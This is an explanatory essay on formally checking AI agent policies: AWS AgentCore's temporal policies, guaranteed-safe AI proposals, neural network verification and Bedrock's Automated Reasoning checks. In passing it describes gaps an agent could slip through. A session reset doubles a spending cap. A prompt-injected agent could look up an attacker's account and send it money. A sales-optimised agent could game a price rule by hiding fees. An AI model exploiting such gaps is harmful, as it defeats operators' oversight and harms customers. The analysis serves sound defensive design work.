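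AWS recommends one session per conversation, or one per user if a limit should cover the whole day. Starting a new session for every request would leave the policies with no history. AWS released a separate rate limiter that counts each user's calls across the gateway by the second or minute, so a new session ID shouldn't reset the count. It limits requests, tokens and connection time, but not the amount of money an agent moves.

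Temporal policies have much tighter quotas than ordinary ones. An engine can hold up to 25 of them, each with up to three temporal operators, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. AWS doesn't explain these limits, but they may reflect the time it takes to search the record, since InfoQ notes that evaluation time can depend on the record's length.

### Amending a policy while an agent is working

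When a customer amends an ordinary Cedar policy, the gateway can apply the new version to the next call, because earlier calls don't matter. A temporal policy depends on the session's history, which the gateway recorded under the old rules, and AWS chose not to carry that history over. Adding or updating a temporal policy therefore invalidates all active sessions under that engine's temporal policies. The agent's next request fails with an error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a broader rule, under which any change to the engine's policies, including a deletion, invalidates these sessions.

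This avoids decisions based on a mixture of old and new rules, but it has the same side effects as any other new session. An agent that got an approval ten minutes ago needs another one, which takes some time. The effect on caps is more serious. An example policy in AWS's documentation refuses a transfer if it would bring the total for the past five minutes to $3,000 or more. An agent can therefore make two transfers of $1,000 but not a third. If somebody then amends any temporal policy in the same engine, even one about a different tool, the agent can make two more transfers in its new session, for a total of $4,000 within five minutes.

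AWS's healthcare example would have a similar gap. The policy forbids an agent from contacting outside services after it has read a patient's record. After an amendment, the new session doesn't show that the agent read the record, but the model may still have the patient's data in its working memory. The gateway would then allow the message that the policy was meant to stop. To prevent this, the application presumably has to restart the agent's conversation as well as its session.

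### No solver comparison for temporal conditions

Cedar's analysis tools do not cover temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS acknowledges this and gives it as the reason for building a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A customer who adds a temporal condition therefore gives up the check that caught the 73-unit order.

AWS's product documentation is less clear. It shows a command that creates a temporal policy in the strict mode, but doesn't explain which problems the analysis can find in the temporal part. For Dogwood policies drafted by a language model, AWS describes checks of the syntax and the names of tools and fields. It doesn't mention a solver, and it leaves a person to judge whether a policy means what its author intended.

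Dogwood's design helps explain the gap. Its interpreter evaluates the temporal condition first and puts the result into the context, and Cedar then makes the decision. In principle, a solver could treat that result as an unknown value, as it does with facts that an application supplies. But this would hide the part of the policy that somebody is likely to amend. In the policy on selling shares, for example, "within 2h" is more permissive than "within 1h", but a solver couldn't prove this if it represented each condition as an unrelated true-or-false variable.

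Temporal conditions also let policies affect one another, which Cedar's designers had ruled out. In Cedar, adding a permit policy can never cause a refusal. Suppose a hospital's agent may send notifications but may not read patients' records, and a temporal policy forbids notifications after a successful reading. The gateway refuses the agent's attempt to read a record, and the agent then sends its notification. If the hospital adds a policy that permits reading, the same agent reads the record, and the gateway refuses the notification. A tool that compares two versions of these policies would have to consider whole sequences of calls, because the policies determine which events enter the event history.

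AWS offers a trial mode, LOG_ONLY, in which the gateway records what a policy would have decided without enforcing it. Customers can use this to test an amendment, but the results cover only the sequences that occur during the trial.

### Errors in AWS's own examples

AWS's walkthrough of temporal policies shows why a stronger check would be useful. It describes seven rules for an agent that trades shares on behalf of a bank's clients and prints a policy for each. At least three of the policies don't do what the walkthrough claims:

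| Rule | What the printed policy does |
|---|---|
| The agent may trade only in a portfolio that its lookup of the client returned | It compares the client profile in the two calls and never mentions the portfolio |
| Trades in one session must not exceed $60,000 in total | It adds up a cost from the agent's price lookups, not from its trades |
| The agent may not trade after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser | It permits trades only if there has been no contact in the past 15 minutes |

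The last policy does the exact opposite of its rule, and replacing "permit" with "forbid" would correct it.

The policies also combine badly, because several are permit policies for the same tool and a trade has to satisfy only one of them. One permits a trade whenever the agent has looked up a price in the past 30 seconds. In an engine with all seven policies, it would allow a $30,000 trade without the approval that another rule requires for trades above $25,000. One example in AWS's documentation avoids this problem by making a spending cap a forbid policy, but another puts the cap in a permit policy.

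These errors appear in a copy republished by HKU SPACE, a continuing education school in Hong Kong, so AWS's own page may differ. The policies are only tutorial examples, but the product's developers wrote them, and customers will probably copy them. If these were ordinary Cedar policies, a compliance team could have a solver look for an allowed trade that breaks one of the rules, but because they are temporal, somebody has to notice the mistake by reading or testing.

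### What the gateway guarantees

If every tool call goes through the gateway, the agent can make only the calls that the policies permit. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* claims that this holds regardless of how a developer has built the agent. The claim is plausible, because neither the policies nor the proofs about them refer to the model. If the developer replaces the model, every earlier result about the policies still holds, whereas any proof about the model's own behaviour would probably have to be redone.

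The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can reach a tool some other way, for example because a developer gave it a database password. Temporal policies also depend on an accurate record of events, which AWS maintains for AgentCore's customers. InfoQ reports that anyone who uses Dogwood elsewhere needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and that AWS does not intend its open-source interpreter for production use.

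The guarantee also does not cover the effects of a permitted call. One of AWS's policies lets an agent transfer money only to an account it has looked up in the same session. This stops the agent from sending money to an account number it made up. But the agent may look up any account, so an attacker who controls it through prompt injection could make it look up the attacker's account and then transfer the money there. In another example, an agent may release new software only after it has called the testing tool. AWS describes this rule as requiring the agent to run the tests, and a policy that required only this would also let the agent release software that had failed them.

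Nearly all of these claims come from AWS, and no independent security evaluation of the product appears to have been published. Outside accounts are mostly news reports and short trials. In Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, a tester asked in English for a policy that would let an agent view orders but not create or change them, and AgentCore drafted a permit policy and a forbid policy. The tester found this convenient for first drafts but couldn't tell how well it would handle harder rules. A trial like this confirms that the feature runs but doesn't establish whether an attacker could get past it.

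Other researchers have tried responses besides allowing or refusing a call. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) presents a language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. The response can be to ask the user for confirmation or to make the language model reconsider its plan. Asking the user keeps the decision outside the model, but a rule that relies on the model reconsidering its plan gives no firm guarantee.

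Dogwood policies can also use a separate detector to judge free text. For example, a policy can block an agent from filing a customer's complaint if the detector's confidence that the text contains a Social Security number is at least 0.2. Such a policy can't be more reliable than the detector, even if its logic is precise.

When AWS's drafting tool translates a company's written rules into Dogwood, it sets aside the rules that Dogwood can't express. It can't translate a rule to remove a Social Security number from a note, because the gateway can refuse a call but not edit it. It can't translate a ban on weekend wire transfers, because Dogwood has no way to represent days of the week. The tool also can't translate a limit on a customer's transfers across simultaneous sessions, because each session has its own history. AWS also lists the rule that agents should always act in the customer's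 best financial interest. This rule doesn't refer to any tool, field or user that a policy could test, and AWS recommends leaving it to the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.

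## Which restrictions AI safety specifications could accept

AWS can recheck an amended policy quickly largely because its policy languages leave so much out. AI safety specifications might be just as easy to amend if the people writing them accepted the same omissions. Guaranteed-safe AI is a hard test of this argument, because its advocates want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world, whereas an access policy only determines which requests are allowed.

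### What guaranteed-safe AI requires

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
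| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" treats a verifier at level 8 or above as necessary for a strong guarantee. At level 8, developers test the system and know how much of its possible behaviour the tests haven't covered. At level 9, they have a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure.

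AWS's checks would score very differently on the scales for world models and specifications. A Cedar proof covers every possible request and entity store, which resembles level 5 for world models. But rules about who may open a file are limited properties that people can formalise fairly easily, so they belong at about level 3 for specifications.

A proof about outcomes is only as good as its world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system with a proof that covers n steps will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

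(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%, even if the proof contains no mistake. An agent that works for weeks could take many more than 1,000 steps.

Some of the tasks that Dalrymple and colleagues call "low-hanging fruit" avoid the problem. One is building a computer that provably refuses a login without the correct credentials, which is effectively an access policy. Another is building a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the proof shows that the synthesizer obeys whatever list of forbidden sequences it holds, somebody can add a pathogen to the list without a new proof, just as AWS's proof of its authorization engine still holds when a policy changes.

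They also describe a more ambitious synthesizer that would reject any sequence that could help produce something harmful. Its verifier would need a model of how molecular structures cause disease. A new discovery about disease could change that model, and every earlier result that depends on it would need to be rechecked.

### Critics of the proposal

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that this approach moves the problem without solving it, because developers still have to convince other people that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time working out directly which threats to worry about. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) similarly argues that formal verification works on fully specified rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules.

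Dickson also claimed that most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. The commenter Agustin_Martinez_Suñe replied that a specification can instead limit the probability of a harmful outcome. The text of the proposal supports this reply, but the reply doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because the verifier would calculate that probability from the same incomplete world model.

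Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system that could carry out a dangerous plan would need to predict the world reliably, so accurate enough models must be possible. This last argument suggests only that a powerful AI system could have such a model, not that people could inspect or trust it.

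Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, responded to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter on the post asked how anyone would produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a description that includes every way a person might react, and possibly some ways that nobody would. A description such as "any message could make a person believe anything" is easy to write but useless, because a verifier that used it would have to reject every message as potentially deceptive.

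Another comment on *In response to critiques* calls it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible. The commenter likes the idea of monitoring AI systems while they run, but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model has stopped matching the world.

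The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to develop these ideas, and the programme's plans have changed since the critics wrote. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original thesis of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026 Ammann, now the programme's director, thought that timely international agreement had become less likely.

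The programme also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that the programme's leaders expected AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without their help. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the current funding cycle closes to proposals on October 31, 2026, and ARIA will consider later ones in the next quarterly cycle. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

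The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, where programs and hardware have exact definitions. This change brings it closer to AWS's work, but it isn't evidence that broader specifications are impossible. Ammann attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, and she still hopes to extend the tools to energy grids and medical devices.

### Three rules under four restrictions

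Suppose a shop wants its AI agent to follow three rules:

- Spending: the agent may spend at most $5,000 a day.
- Approval: it must get a manager's approval before it does anything irreversible.
- Honesty: it must not deceive the customer.

AWS's older policy language has a fixed vocabulary, keeps no record of earlier requests, can't add or multiply, and can't refer to the consequences of a request. The three rules fare very differently under these restrictions:

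| Restriction | Spending | Approval | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | Works if every way of spending has an amount that the policy can test | Works for a list of named actions | Catches only particular kinds of false statement |
| No state | Limits each payment but not the day's total | Works if the request carries the approval, but the agent can reuse it | Misses contradictions between messages |
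| No arithmetic | Can compare an amount with a limit, but can't calculate the amount | Loses almost nothing | Can't check a total that the agent quotes |
| No consequences | Loses almost nothing | Replaces "irreversible" with a list | Loses most of the rule |

**Fixed vocabulary.** The spending rule needs a list of every tool that can cost the shop money. A payment tool belongs on it, but the agent could also cost the shop money by signing up for a subscription or promising a customer a discount. The approval rule has a similar difficulty, because whether an action is reversible can depend on the situation. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible if there is a backup.

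The shop could list the reversible actions and require approval for everything else. A new tool would then need approval until somebody classified it, much as AWS refuses any request that no statement allows. This is safe, but managers would have to approve many harmless actions and might stop reading the requests carefully.

For honesty, the vocabulary could include both the price in the shop's catalogue and the price the agent quotes, and a policy could require the two to match. This would prevent one kind of lie, and the shop could add policies against other kinds one at a time.

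A policy that keeps **no state** can't enforce a daily total, as with repeated refunds in AgentCore. The shop could get around this by giving the agent a prepaid account and loading $5,000 into it every morning. The payment company would then refuse any purchase that exceeded the balance. Its software would track the total instead of the policy, but proofs about the policy wouldn't cover that software.

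Rules that require approval fit these restrictions better. A manager could sign a message that names the exact action, such as "delete order 4417", and the agent could attach it to the request. The gateway would check the signature, and the policy would check that the approved action matches the requested one. The agent could reuse the approval until it expired. This is harmless for a deletion, because the order is already gone, but reusing a payment approval would cost money each time.

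Some formal tools work without this restriction. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against a reviewed policy, trusted information about the current state, and the history of earlier calls. Its developers proved the checking procedure correct, but its guarantees depend on the specification and on the inputs being trustworthy. Deciding one call with a known history is also easier than comparing two versions of a policy across all possible histories, which someone amending the policy would want to do.

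**The policy language could exclude arithmetic.** An agent may know the quantity q and unit price c of a purchase, so a policy with a $5,000 limit would have to test whether q × c ≤ 5,000. Solvers handle sums and multiplication by a fixed number well. Multiplying two unknowns is much harder, and for whole numbers of unlimited size, no algorithm can solve every problem that involves it.

Specifications could therefore partly relax this restriction by allowing policies to add unknowns but not multiply them together. Alternatively, the gateway could calculate the cost and pass it to the policy, but a proof about the policy wouldn't cover that calculation.

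**Barring rules from depending on consequences** would hardly affect the spending rule, which concerns the payment itself. But the honesty rule depends on what the customer ends up believing. For example, "The battery lasts ten hours" may be true in the laboratory but misleading to a customer who has just said they need it for a winter expedition.

The shop could instead forbid the agent to say anything it "believes" to be false, which would avoid having to model the customer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a similar rule for harmful advice. They point out that verifying it would require a reliable way to extract an AI system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands the system's inner workings. They mention a similar difficulty for a rule that an AI system must never lie.

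That leaves proxies, such as the rule about catalogue prices. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises for it. An agent that the shop has trained to maximise sales could always quote the correct price but never mention a compulsory delivery fee. Its developers could add a rule about fees, but the agent might then omit something else.

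A shop that wanted a sound rule could let the agent send only sentences that its lawyers had approved. The rule would be easy to check and amend, and the agent couldn't invent a lie. But it couldn't answer unexpected questions either, so the shop would lose most of the benefit of using a language model.

### Proving that a trained model obeys

A gateway can enforce the spending and approval rules without any proof about the model. But if developers want a proof about the model itself, for instance because it controls a machine whose safe commands nobody can list in advance, amending the specification takes much more work.

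Many neural networks contain units that calculate max(0, x), which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. A solver can treat each unit as two cases. Here is a tiny network with two of them, which chooses a speed y from a sensor reading x between 0 and 5:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 2)

Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 3. If x is below 2, the second unit outputs zero and y equals x. If x is 2 or more, y is 2. Therefore y, the speed, never exceeds 2, so the property holds.

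The owners now lower the limit to 1. A reading of 1.5 gives a speed of 1.5, so the network violates the amended specification. A customer with a faulty access policy can find the statement responsible and edit it, but developers usually repair a network by retraining it. Retraining can change the numbers in every unit, so the solver has to go through the cases again. Infer avoids repeating work on ordinary programs by reusing its summaries of unchanged procedures, but a retrained network may have no unchanged parts.

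The number of cases can double with each additional unit, so 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most of them without checking each one, but no known method is always fast. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. They tested networks from an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 units. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but the properties they check are often narrow, such as that a slight change to a particular image never changes its label.

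Neural networks are harder to check than policies in the typical case. People write policies that distinguish between only a few kinds of request, whereas training gives developers no reason to expect a network to have such a simple structure. The worst case doesn't explain the difference, because Zelkova's problem is PSPACE-complete and therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

Ammann accepts that a direct proof may not be tractable for something like a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. One alternative is a certificate, a compact mathematical object that shows that a property holds and that is much easier to check than to find.

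For example, suppose a controller halves a machine's deviation x from its target at each step. The function V(x) = x² then never increases, because (x/2)² is at most x², so if x starts between −8 and 8, it stays in that range. Finding V may take a long time, but a checker only has to confirm the inequality.

This certificate also remains valid after some amendments. It proves that the deviation stays within 10, and if the owners reduce the limit to 9, it proves that the deviation stays within the new limit too. But if the developers retrain the controller, the checker has to test V against the new controller, and they may need to search for another function.

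Ammann also describes systems in which a monitor can switch from the main controller to a backup. If the monitor always reacts in time and the backup is simple enough to verify, the proof could depend mainly on those two parts, and developers could replace the neural network in the main controller without starting the proof again. A shop's agent could also have a backup, such as handing the conversation to an employee. But the monitor would have to detect deception, which nobody has managed to specify.

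The ARIA programme aims to reduce the work of repeatedly checking large collections of models and proofs. Ammann's plan is to check incrementally, so that adding a fact doesn't require the tools to recheck everything else. This is still a design goal, with no published measurements comparable to Zelkova's.

### How many amendments fit into a day

A day has 86,400 seconds. If one checker works without a break and handles one amendment at a time, the number it can process is 86,400 divided by the seconds each check takes:

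| Time per check | Where the figure comes from | Amendments per day |
|---|---|---|
| 160 milliseconds | Zelkova answered 99% of questions within this time | 540,000 |
| 15 minutes | Infer's average time for a code change at Facebook | 96 |
| 6 hours | An invented figure for a difficult proof | 4 |

These comparisons are inexact because Zelkova proves a property of a short policy, whereas Infer only searches a large program for bugs. They are also based on a single check per amendment. A developer with 100 differently trained models would have to check all of them after amending a shared specification. At six hours each, this would take one checker 25 days. More checkers would shorten the total, but each check would still take six hours.

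Retraining can matter more than the speed of the checker. Let V be the time for a check, R the time to retrain the model, and p the probability that a check fails. If each attempt is independent of the others, the average time until a model passes is

V + p/(1 − p) × (R + V).

Suppose half of all checks fail and each failure requires a week of retraining. The developers then need two checks and one retraining on average. An amendment takes seven and a half days if each check takes six hours, and still takes seven if checks are as fast as Zelkova's. A faster solver would therefore save little time unless most models already complied with the amended specification.

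People also limit how fast a specification can be amended. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per amendment can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, even if the solver could process half a million. AWS found a similar limit with Zelkova, because customers had trouble writing specifications for it.

### Rules that start out as prose

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into formal logic before a solver can use them. AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that automates much of this translation. It is part of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for using AI models. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says the service is meant to validate a language model's statements against a customer's policy. The service falls between access policies and AI safety specifications, because its rules are formal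 but the text it checks is not.

The customer uploads a document, such as a company's rules on parental leave. According to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, the service translates it into logical rules and a list of variables. One rule might be:

```
if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave
```

When a chatbot answers an employee's question, language models translate the conversation into values for these variables, using a written description of each one. A logical check then compares the values with the rules and returns a result:

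| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | The rules prove that the answer is correct |
| INVALID | The rules contradict the answer |
| SATISFIABLE | The answer is correct under some conditions but not others |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The facts contradict each other, or the rules do |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models disagreed about what the text means |

These results can be used to check part of the honesty rule. INVALID identifies a false statement about the company's rules. SATISFIABLE can identify some misleading omissions, such as when the chatbot tells an employee that they qualify for leave but doesn't mention the minimum length of employment. The service can't detect omissions that the document's rules don't cover, and it doesn't assess what the employee will believe.

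*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presents the underlying research, and *VERAFI* (2025) describes the Bedrock service as a practical implementation of the approach. AWS claims "up to 99% verification accuracy" in *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, but this figure is a maximum and applies only to unambiguous translations.

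Suppose the models flag 200 of 1,000 answers as ambiguous. The claim then covers only the other 800, of which about eight would be wrong at best. "Up to 99%" also describes the best result, not the average. A single percentage doesn't show how hard the test questions were, or how many errors were false answers that the service accepted, which would be the more dangerous kind.

A translation can be unambiguous and still wrong. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example in which "2 years" is translated as a tenure of 2 months because the variable's description didn't include the conversion from years to months. The solver would then apply the rules correctly to the wrong number. Customers can lower the level of agreement the service requires between its models, but AWS warns that this lets more incorrect translations through.

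The same guide contains a mistake in one of its example rules. The policy should require 12 months of tenure, but the suggested rule makes full-time employees ineligible if their tenure is 12 months or less. An employee with exactly 12 complete months meets the requirement as stated in English, but the rule denies them leave. No solver could find this error from the rule alone, because "more than 12" is as logically consistent as "at least 12".

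Another suggested repair removes a prohibition. A policy has one rule that makes full-time employees eligible for leave and another that makes anyone with six months' tenure or less ineligible. These conflict for new full-time employees, so AWS proposes replacing both with a single rule:

```
if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 6, then eligibleForLeave
```

This resolves the conflict but no longer covers an employee with three months' tenure. If a chatbot told that employee they were eligible, the result should be SATISFIABLE, whereas the old prohibition alone would have given INVALID.

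### Repairs that a person has to approve

Customers used to correct such policies largely by hand. On June 23, 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two automated ways to repair them. One rewrites unclear variable descriptions, and the other changes the rules using the customer's source document and a set of tests, each with an expected result.

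In AWS's walkthrough, a chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify for parental leave. The customer expects the test to return INVALID, but it returns VALID because the policy grants leave after six months and doesn't mention part-time employees. The customer asks the service to exclude part-time employees. Adding a rule that excludes them without changing the old one would create a conflict, because the old rule would still make this employee eligible. The service therefore tries policy changes against the saved tests and revises those changes until the failing tests pass, which usually takes one to a few minutes.

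The service then shows the customer the proposed changes and the result of every test before and after them. The policy does not change until the customer accepts. AWS says customers can accept "with confidence" if the tests that failed now pass and the others still pass.

That advice is too optimistic, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. The service could make the failing test pass by excluding part-time employees who have worked there for less than nine months. An employee with ten months would still qualify, and no test in the example would reveal it. AWS can compare the old and new versions of an access policy on every possible request, and a similar comparison here would show the reviewer everything that an amendment changed.

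AWS offers a further check, called a fidelity report. It scores how much of the source document the policy covers and how accurately the rules reflect it, and links each rule to the sentences that support it. AWS advises customers to compare the reports from before and after a change, and to reconsider the change if accuracy drops.

The value of human approval depends on how well the reviewer understands the change. In a user study, *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* found that people reviewed changes to access policies with 39% accuracy on the hardest task, and with 93% accuracy when a tool described precisely which requests a policy allows. A reviewer who sees only a list of edited rules may therefore approve an amendment they would reject if they understood it.

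Researchers are also looking for better ways to catch translation errors. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates medical device requirements several times and compares the results, which exposes ambiguities that a single translation would hide. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tested this on Texas transport and wildlife laws.

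Both methods look for disagreement, so they can miss an error that the model makes every time. If the model always interprets "12 months or more" as "more than 12 months", the versions will agree on a wrong rule.

A developer could skip the translation and ask a language model directly whether an answer follows the rules. This would remove nearly all the restrictions on what a specification can express, including the ban on vague words such as "deceive", and the developer could amend the specification just by editing a sentence. But *Position* (2026) points out that soundness then becomes probabilistic, and that even strong learned verifiers accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues put natural-language rules that a black-box AI system interprets at level 2 of their specification scale, one level below hand-written formal rules for limited properties.
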